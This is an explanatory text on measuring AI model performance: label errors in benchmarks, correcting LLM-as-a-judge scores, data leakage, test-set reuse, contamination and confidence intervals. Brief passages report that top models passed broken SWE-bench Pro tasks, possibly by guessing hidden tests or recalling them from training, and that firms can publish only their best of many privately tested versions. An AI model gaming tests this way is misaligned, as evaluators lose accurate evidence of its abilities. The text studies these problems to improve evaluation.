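Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so the two radiologists agree much less than "90%" suggests. Even a high kappa does not prove that the answers are right, since people with the same training can make the same mistakes.

Testers can calculate agreement between annotators only if they keep each annotator's answers. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan in the Interpretation of Non-Contrast Head CT in Acute Ischemic Stroke* tested a program that looks for strokes in brain scans. The researchers could not report agreement because their data contained only the readers' final consensus. Instead, they recalculated the program's accuracy assuming that the consensus had a sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.99 and a specificity from 0.97 to 0.999. This is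 a sensible way to find out how much a result depends on the consensus being right, but the two separate readings would have given some evidence about its actual error rates.

How testers handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If one radiologist overlooked a shadow, a discussion or a third reader can settle the matter. If the instructions were vague, the testers need to rewrite them and have the cases graded again. But competent people may also disagree for good reason. A patient either has tuberculosis or doesn't, so if experts remain split after a careful look, the X-ray probably can't answer the question and the testers need another source, such as a laboratory test. No such test could settle whether a short reply is more helpful than a thorough one. A majority vote on that question would hide that, say, three graders in ten preferred the other reply. Testers can instead record the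 split and score the model against it, or accept either answer as right.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that even simple labelling tasks commonly include cases without a single clear answer. They took 5,440 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, whose labels a program had marked as doubtful, and showed each one to five crowdsourced workers. For 2,916 pictures, fewer than three workers confirmed the label. A majority agreed on a different label for 1,428 of these. For 597 both the old label and the program's suggestion applied, for 293 neither did, and for 598 the workers reached no majority. Just over half of the 2,916 therefore had no agreed replacement label, and Northcutt and colleagues left those pictures out when they recalculated the accuracy of various models.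 There was no obvious alternative, but leaving them out may well make the test easier, since unclear pictures are often difficult.

### Wrong answers in well-known test sets

Northcutt and colleagues checked the labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound, including ImageNet. Their program compared each label with the probabilities given by a model that had not trained on that example, and marked the label as doubtful if the model rated another label much more likely. On average, 51% of the doubtful labels proved to be wrong. The estimated error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (doodles). These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the program did not mark.

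Northcutt and colleagues also examined how label errors affect comparisons between models on ImageNet and a smaller image set. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking. But larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled pictures became 6% more prevalent. Makers whose own data contains more wrong labels could therefore choose the worse model.

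*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of check part of the formal argument for a model's quality. In its example, a program marks doubtful labels on pictures of traffic signs, people review those labels, and an assessor can later inspect the record.

Audits of recent tests for advanced models have found much higher error rates, possibly because the answers are much harder to check. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives the description of a real software problem and the code from before programmers fixed it. Hidden tests, mostly from the programmers' own fix, determine whether the model's solution counts as correct. OpenAI created this set of 500 problems in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a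 second review of 138 of these problems, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every fault they reported.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that were not in the description. In one of these, the description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

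OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as doubtful. AI agents then investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, which classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Engineers, five per task, formed their own views before seeing the filter's analysis and counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tasks were too easy to pass because their tests covered too little of the requested feature. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

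Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%, so the best models must have passed some of the broken ones. Either the tests accepted incomplete work, or the models guessed what the hidden tests required or had seen it in training.

Even mathematics problems with definite answers can contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

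### Re-reading only the model's mistakes

Testers who suspect errors in their reference set naturally start with the cases the model got wrong. Suppose the makers of the invented X-ray model send the 14 missed X-rays to a second panel, which judges 4 of them healthy. The set now has 196 diseased X-rays, of which the model flagged 186, so the model's sensitivity rises from 93% to 186/196, or 94.9%.

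The 4 corrections may all be right, but nobody has rechecked the 186 hits. Some of those X-rays may also be healthy, which would make the model's flags false alarms. Likewise, any diseased X-ray among the 1,620 that the model left unflagged and the reference set lists as healthy is a missed case. Testers who re-read only the disagreements can clear apparent errors but can't discover these hidden ones, so the score can only rise.

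Medical researchers call this practice discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say it is usually not recommended because its estimates are biased. In newer versions, researchers also retest some of the cases on which the test and the reference agreed, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues want more research into whether this removes the bias. In *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, the researchers re-examined patients with conflicting results, using antibody tests, further laboratory tests, and hospital and death records. They also made a separate statistical adjustment for errors in the reference, rather than relying on the re-examined cases alone.

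For the X-ray model, a fairer re-check would mix the 14 misses with random samples of the hits, the false alarms and the unflagged healthy X-rays. The second panel would read them all without knowing what the model or the first panel had decided, and the testers would weight the results by the size of each group.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was one-sided in the same way, since it covered only problems that o3 often failed. This suited OpenAI's aim of finding out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. But the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems, and the audit cannot be used to calculate a corrected score. The engineers did not review the problems that o3 solved, where tests that wrongly accept bad solutions are most likely to be found.

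### Checking an automated grader

The hidden tests in SWE-bench are a kind of automated grader. Nobody can write such tests for a summary or a chatbot's reply, so testers often have another language model grade the outputs, a practice known as "LLM-as-a-judge". To find out how far they can trust it, they need a smaller set of outputs that people have graded as well. (Papers on the subject call this the calibration set, but it has nothing to do with the calibration of stated probabilities.)

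Suppose that a grader passes 80% of a chatbot's replies. On the human-graded set, it passes 95% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones, so its sensitivity *q*₁ is 0.95 and its specificity *q*₀ is 0.70. Let θ be the true share of good replies. The grader's pass rate *p* is made up of good replies that it rightly passes and bad replies that it wrongly passes:

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

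Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) = (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) ≈ 0.77.

About 77% of the replies are good. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade.

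The grader's error is three points in this example, but its size and direction depend on the model under test. The same grader would pass 62.5% of the replies from a model that gets 50% right, and about 92% of those from a model that gets 95% right. The raw score is too high for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one, so a real difference of 45 points shrinks to about 29. Reporting only how often the grader agrees with people would hide these errors. In the example, they agree on 89% of the replies, even though the grader passes nearly a third of the bad ones.

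### How certain the corrected score is

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one appears to be, because *q*₀ and *q*₁ are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of replies that only the grader marked, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the human-graded set. With *n* = 1,000 and 100 human-graded replies of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around 77% extends about 7 points either way. An interval based on the grader's marks alone would extend only 2.5 points, but around the wrong value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals of that naive kind almost never contained the true value at most levels of accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

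Having the grader mark more replies does little to narrow the interval. Even with an unlimited number, the interval in the example would still extend about 6 points either way, and only more human grades would narrow it further. If people graded 200 randomly chosen replies and the testers ignored the grader, the interval would extend about 5.8 points either way.

Lee and colleagues work out when a grader is worth using. A grader that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right more than about 85% of the time to beat human grades alone. That is the threshold when half of the outputs are good, which is the most favourable case, and it is higher otherwise. They tried seven graders on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate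 enough.

Testers can also correct the score by prediction-powered inference. They take the grader's pass rate on the large set and subtract the amount by which the grader's pass rate exceeded the human pass rate on the smaller set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples, if the human-graded outputs are a random subset of all the outputs. A refined version, PPI++, gives a worse grader less weight and uses only the human grades if the grader is useless.

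If the human-graded outputs are not a random subset, prediction-powered inference can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the testers assembled 100 good replies and 100 bad ones. The grader passes 62.5% of these, while people pass 50%, so the grader's pass rate appears to be 12.5 points too high. Subtracting 12.5 points from the grader's 80% gives 67.5%, well below the true 77%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 77%, because it treats the errors on good and bad replies separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it because people often assemble human-graded sets in advance to study a grader's errors. Testers who can draw the human-graded outputs at random have good reason to follow Chen and colleagues instead.

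### When the correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's *J*, which is *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, or 0.65 in the example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a grader better than random guessing, or a *J* above zero. If *J* is only slightly above zero, small errors in the estimates become very large errors in the result.

The correction can also fail when testers measure a grader's error rates on one model's outputs and apply them to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence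 interval from 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++, using separate human-graded answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

A shared correction can mislead even when *J* is decent for both models. On mathematics questions, the same grader's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two models performed almost equally well, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a low *J*, or one that differs between models, as a warning sign, but does not treat a good *J* as proof that a correction is safe.

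Fiedler wants reports to state whether the scores are corrected and by what method, how many outputs people graded, and whether the compared models share those graded outputs. The reports should also give the grader's sensitivity, specificity and *J* with confidence intervals, and the difference in *J* between models. If these figures look bad, testers should weaken their claim and not pick the method with the most favourable result. None of these methods corrects errors in the human grades, and Lee and colleagues assume that the human graders have settled their disagreements. If competent graders split seven to three on many of the chatbot's replies, the corrected 77% will partly depend on how the testers count those replies.

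## Keeping the test data independent of development

A score estimates a model's true error rate only if nobody used the test cases to build the model. Developers can break this condition without noticing. They may train on one X-ray of a patient and test on another, or try so many versions of the model that one passes by luck. A language model may have been trained on web pages that contain the test questions. In each case, the score can be too high even if all the reference answers are correct.

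In machine learning, a "validation set" is usually a development set, but in medicine and regulation, validating a model means confirming how well the finished version performs. A doctor who reads that a model reached 93% "on the validation set" may therefore mistake a figure from the selection stage for the final result. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet, because most papers developed and tested their models on the same pictures. Whatever a set is called, a reader should ask whether anybody used it to make a choice about the model.

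### Three methods of internal validation

"Internal validation", in the medical sense of "validation", means measuring a model on data from the same source as its training data. In the simplest method, a single split, the makers set aside a random fifth of their cases, build the model on the rest and score it once on the fifth they set aside. This works well with tens of thousands of cases, because enough remain for training, the score is precise, and the model scored is the one the makers will release. With 200 cases, 20 of them diseased, the test set would contain about four diseased cases. Missing one of the four would lower the sensitivity by 25 percentage points, and another random split could easily give a different result.

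Cross-validation makes better use of a small collection. The ten-fold version goes like this:

1. The makers divide the cases at random into ten equal parts.
2. They build a model on nine parts and score it on the tenth.
3. They repeat this until each part has served as the test data once.
4. They combine the ten results, then build the final model on all the cases.

In ten-fold cross-validation, every case counts towards the score, and no model is tested on a case it was trained on. But the developers have to train ten times, which may be impractical for a large neural network. The score measures their method of building models, because nobody tests the final model itself. It also tends to be slightly low, because each of the ten models learned from only 90% of the data. If the developers also use these scores to choose settings, the winning score will be too high. To avoid this, they can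 choose the settings by running a separate cross-validation within each training set of nine parts.

The bootstrap correction for optimism also lets the makers build the final model on every case. They start with its apparent performance, which is its score on the data that built it, and estimate how much too high that is:

1. From their *n* cases they draw *n* at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all.
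2. They build a model on this sample, repeating every step of their usual procedure.
3. They score it on the sample and on the original *n* cases. The difference is the optimism.
4. They do this perhaps 200 times and subtract the average optimism from the apparent performance.

If the apparent accuracy is 90% and the average optimism is 4 percentage points, the corrected accuracy is 86%. The method suits small datasets and simple models, such as a formula with a few risk factors, because it uses all the data and gives fairly stable estimates.

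The bootstrap correction for optimism can fail badly with a model that memorises. For example, on a task with two equally common answers, a model that memorises every training case and guesses at random on all others has a true accuracy of 50% on new cases. A bootstrap sample contains on average about 63% of the original cases, so the model scores 100% on the sample and 0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 50% ≈ 82% on the originals. The estimated optimism is therefore 18 points, and the "corrected" accuracy is 82%. Large neural networks can memorise much of their training data, so it is safer to test them with a split or, if they can be trained several times, cross-validation.

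### Leakage and the unit of the split

All three methods assume that the held-back cases are independent of the training cases. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers that arises from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. New cases won't show this relationship, so leakage usually makes the score too high.

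Suppose every patient in a collection has two chest X-rays, and the makers put a random fifth of the X-rays in the test set and the rest in the training set. For each test X-ray, there is about an 80% chance that the same patient's other X-ray is in the training set. The model can then recognise the shape of the ribs or an old scar and repeat the answer it learned for that patient. This inflates its test score without making it more accurate on new patients. The makers can prevent this by randomly assigning patients instead of X-rays, so that both of a patient's images go into the same set.

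The right unit depends on what the makers want to claim.

| Unit of the split | Claim it supports | What a random split of X-rays could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The model works on new patients at the same clinics. | The model recognises individual patients. |
| Site | The model works at clinics that supplied no training data. | The model relies on the look of each clinic's images. |
| Date | The model works on patients who come later. | The model has learned from cases that came after the test cases. |

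Splitting the data by site or by date is a step towards external validation. Splitting by patient isn't always necessary. Kapoor and Narayanan accept dependence between training and test cases if the claim is about cases with the same dependence. For example, a model that will only follow the progress of known patients may train on their earlier X-rays.

Shared patients are one of eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish. Researchers may have no test set, leave duplicates in both the training and test sets, or use the whole dataset, including the test data, to fill in missing values or select the model's inputs. They may give the model an input it should not have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. A test set can also come from the wrong period or leave out difficult cases, as when researchers tested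 a model for diagnosing autism after removing the borderline patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 studies. In radiology, for example, Gidwani and colleagues found pitfalls in 39 of the 50 studies they reviewed. The list's totals do not show how common leakage is across science, because they cover only fields where someone looked for it. They are probably also far too low, because most of the reviewers read only the papers and not the code. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* calls the figure of about 650 studies a vast underestimate.

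Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four studies that predicted civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. Each study claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, the model's inputs included stand-ins for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the articles, so an assessor also needs the code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask researchers to fill in a 21-question "model info sheet", in which they must argue that each type of leakage is absent.

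### Using the same test set again and again

Even if no test case enters the training data, the makers can fit a model to the test set through their own choices. Suppose that the makers of the invented X-ray model build 100 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and score them all on the 200 diseased X-rays. If the versions make their errors independently, each score has a standard error of

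√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The best of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner shows a sensitivity of about 95%. It missed about 10 cases where a typical version missed 20, but only by luck, and on fresh cases it would average 90% like the others. Versions from one team tend to fail on the same X-rays, which makes the gain smaller in practice. The makers can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on a development set and scoring only that version on the test set.

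Companies can exploit the same effect in public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company can privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A model with a 50-point lead should win roughly 57% of the votes against its rival.

If the makers compare a fixed list of models, a statistician can correct for the number compared. The correction is much harder if they look at each score before deciding what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who does this with pure noise. Each of 20,000 cases had random values for 10,000 variables and a random label, and the analyst held back half of the cases. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the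 label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. No classifier can predict random labels more than 50% of the time, but this one scored over 63% on the held-back half. Cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have solved this, because the analyst would still have chosen the variables and tested the classifier on the same data.

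Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-back data and submits each model to a program called Thresholdout, which compares the model's scores on the training and held-back data. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-back cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-back score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. The program stops answering when the budget runs out. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with *n* held-back cases drawn at random, the program can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows no faster than about *n*².

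On the noise data, Thresholdout prevented the false result. But the experiment used a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires, and the reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, which is more than the 3 points by which the invented X-ray model passed its sensitivity criterion. Large neural networks often score far better on their training data than on other data, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The proof also allows the makers to compare against a development set instead of the training data. A reusable holdout therefore seems more useful during development than for the final decision.

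Organisers of machine-learning competitions limit feedback in simpler ways by rounding scores and restricting how often a team may submit. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call these heuristics poorly understood and offer an algorithm with proven guarantees. The algorithm gives a team a new score only when a submission clearly beats the team's previous best. For the X-ray model, a person outside the development team could hold the test set, record every use of it, and replace it with new cases after an agreed number of uses.

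### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test pictures for almost ten years, and many suspected that the models were fitted to those pictures. Recht and colleagues checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures. They took new pictures from the original sources and gave the people selecting them the original instructions.

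Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the rankings hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped from first place to third, while the much older AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

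A model that led another by 10 points on the old pictures therefore led by about 11 on the new ones. The newest models, which came after the most tuning, lost slightly less than the others. They should have lost the most if repeated use had been the main cause of the drop.

The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures, so chance could explain only about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder. They assembled three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates. The sets differed in how readily people had recognised the pictures as examples of their class, with average selection rates of 73%, 85% and 93%. Compared with the original test, accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points respectively.

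The first of these sets was meant to match the original in this respect, which left its drop of 11.7 points unexplained. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the matching. Only a few people had judged each picture, so a mediocre picture could get many votes by chance and pass for a good one. After they measured the votes again and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

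These results are evidence against repeated use as the main cause, but Recht and colleagues could not rule it out, because it might have raised every model's score by about the same amount and left the rankings unchanged. Their finding is also little reassurance for makers with small test sets. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 equally good models would add only about half a point on the original ImageNet test, which had 50,000 pictures, but about five points on a test of 200 X-rays.

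### Contamination in language models

Researchers who trained on ImageNet knew which pictures their models had seen, but makers of language models gather text from much of the internet, including published tests and discussions of the answers. Contamination is the presence of test cases, or close copies, in the training data. It raises the score when the model recalls answers it could not have worked out. If the model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions, and would have answered a share *s* of those correctly anyway, its score rises by *c*(1 − *s*). With *c* = 10% and *s* = 60%, the gain is 4 percentage points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

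Developers can search the training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can rarely run such a search because companies seldom publish their training data. An outsider can instead give the model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the rest word for word. If it does this with a long and unusual text, the question was almost certainly in the training data. A model that doesn't reproduce the text may still have learned the answer without memorizing the wording. Testers can also reword the questions and check whether the score drops, though a drop may mean only that the new wording is less clear.

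Another method is to compare the model's scores on questions published before and after its training. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 older Codeforces programming problems and none of 10 recent ones. Such a large gap strongly suggests memorisation, although 20 problems are too few to show how much contamination raised the model's overall score. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, since the newer problems might simply be more difficult.

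Results from newer models can be just as ambiguous. The best models must have passed some broken SWE-bench Pro tasks, and contamination is only one possible explanation.

### Secret test sets

Because contamination is hard to detect, some testers keep their questions secret. This is harder with a language model than with a school exam. Truong and colleagues point out that a tester who uses a company's model over the internet has to send it every question in full, and the company could record the questions and later train on them. To guard against this, testers have usually relied on contracts and on promises not to keep records.

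Google DeepMind tried a technical safeguard in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in a sealed computing environment, where the evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and Google could not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators were the organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. This method protects the questions during the test, but it can't show whether the model had already learned similar ones elsewhere.

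The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a broader programme of tests on secret data, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). In its overview of July 24, NIST (2026) invites organisations to supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers to submit models voluntarily. NIST runs the tests itself and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The first results cover one model on three tests, which are listed in the *AITE Overview* as quantum dot control (641 trials), curation of human genetic variants (10,000 trials) and recognition of public safety events in images (3,000 trials). In all three, the model receives text and images and answers in text. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that, with so few datasets, results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

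Organisers need to limit submissions as well as keep the test data secret. A developer who submits many versions and sees every score can overfit to secret data by picking the version that scored best by chance.

Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. Northcutt and colleagues could find wrong labels in ten well-known collections because anyone could download the data. When a test is secret, the public depends on the organisers to find faulty questions, and Truong and colleagues warn that organisers who sell consulting to the companies they rank may have a reason to favour them. They recommend keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. NIST partly does this by publishing a plan for each test, but readers can't use a plan to check whether a particular answer is right. Organisers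 could make such checks possible by retiring some questions each year and publishing them with their answers, but they would then have to write replacements.

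## How many cases a claim needs

Even if every accepted answer is right and nobody used the test cases during development, a score depends partly on which cases the testers happened to draw. The invented X-ray model flagged 186 of 200 diseased X-rays, but it might have flagged 181 or 190 of another 200 from the same clinics. The testers have to estimate how far chance could have moved the score before they claim anything about the model's true sensitivity.

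### From a score to an interval

Suppose that a model's true sensitivity is *p* and that testers try it on *n* diseased cases. If they repeated the test many times with fresh cases, the observed share *p̂* would vary around *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of the results would fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The Wilson interval works backwards from this. It contains every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the result the testers actually got. With *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

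[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 186 successes in 200 cases, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.9396 ± 0.0366)/1.0192, or 88.6% to 95.8%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate.

The observed sensitivity of 93% meets the makers' criterion of 90%. But a true sensitivity of 89% is compatible with this result, so the data do not show that the true sensitivity reaches 90%. A model with a true sensitivity of 88% would score 90% or more on 200 cases over a fifth of the time. To guard against this, makers can require the lower end of the interval, not just the score, to reach 90%.

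At the same observed rate, the lower end reaches 90% when the gap of 3 points equals 1.96 standard errors:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 384,

so the makers would need about 385 diseased cases. That is still optimistic as a plan. If the true sensitivity is exactly 93%, about half of all such test sets will give a lower score than 93% and fail the stricter requirement. For an 80% chance of success, the makers need about 720. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the distance between the expected score and the criterion roughly quadruples the number of cases.

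If only the lower end matters here, the makers could use a one-sided limit, provided they choose it beforehand. This replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and reduces the 385 cases to about 271. With 200 cases, the one-sided limit is 89.4%, still below 90%. The makers should also fix the number of cases in advance. If they keep adding X-rays and stop as soon as the limit exceeds 90%, they give a weak model many chances to pass by luck.

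The model left 1,620 of 1,800 healthy X-rays unflagged, which gives an interval for specificity from 88.5% to 91.3%. The whole interval is above the required 85%, so the data support this claim. The interval is narrower than the one for sensitivity because the set has nine times as many healthy X-rays as diseased ones. Adding more healthy X-rays would not improve the estimate of sensitivity.

### When the textbook formula fails

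Many reports use a simpler interval, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), which calculates the standard error from the observed rate. For 186 of 200 it gives 89.5% to 96.5%, close to Wilson's interval. It is unreliable when there are few cases or few errors. If a model flags 19 of 20 diseased X-rays, the upper end is 105%. If it flags all 20, the interval has zero width at 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's interval for 20 of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

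In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock's rule of thumb is to use a normal approximation for a failure rate only if they expect more than 30 failures. Otherwise they recommend an exact method, which calculates the probabilities of the possible counts directly. The X-ray model missed only 14 cases, which is enough for Wilson's interval, but an exact interval is safer with two or three failures.

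### Related cases count for less

All of these formulas assume independent cases. Suppose that the 200 diseased X-rays came from 100 patients, two from each, and that the model always got both of a patient's X-rays right or both wrong. The second X-ray would then add no information, and the testers would really have 100 cases. Usually the relation is weaker. If each group contains *m* cases and the correlation between errors within a group is ρ, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision is

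*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With two X-rays per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between them, 200 X-rays give about as much information as 133 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 87.4% and 96.2%. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. If the 200 come from ten clinics with 20 each, a correlation of 0.05 within clinics reduces them to about 103. Testers who don't know the correlation can estimate how much the score varies with a bootstrap that draws whole patients or clinics instead of single X-rays, but ten clinics are very few for this, however many X-rays each one provides.

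### Models that answer differently each time

An X-ray model normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same image. A language model's output is often partly random, so its answer to the same question can be right one time and wrong the next. Testers can ask each question several times, but answers to the same question are related, so five answers to each of 200 questions are not equivalent to one answer to each of 1,000 questions.

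How much repeating the questions helps depends on how the model fails. For example, two hypothetical models each score about 70% on 200 questions. The steady model gets the same 70% of the questions right on every run. The erratic model has a 70% chance of getting each question right on each run. Nobody can tell them apart after a single run, but the erratic model will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 17% of the time.

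Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, *W* the average variance within a question, *n* the number of questions and *K* the number of runs. The score's variance is then

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

as an estimate for similar questions in general. As an estimate for these 200 questions alone, only the *W* term applies, because no other questions come into it. For the two invented models, the standard errors in percentage points are:

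| Claim and number of runs | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| These 200 questions, one run | 0 | 3.2 |
| These 200 questions, five runs | 0 | 1.4 |
| Similar questions, one run | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Similar questions, five runs | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Researchers at Princeton University recommend repeated runs in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on a study in which they ran each task five times on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They argue that makers can do something about a model that always fails on the same tasks, but that a model that fails on different tasks each time is much harder to guard against. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while an overall measure of reliability, which included consistency between runs, improved only slightly. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more accurate model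 is also more reliable. The researchers think 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but too little for one that works alone.

### A fixed benchmark or questions like it

The US standards institute's report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), names the two kinds of claim in the table. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. A company that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one on a particular exam needs only benchmark accuracy. The makers of the X-ray model want to make a claim about future patients, so they need generalized accuracy, which their Wilson interval estimates.

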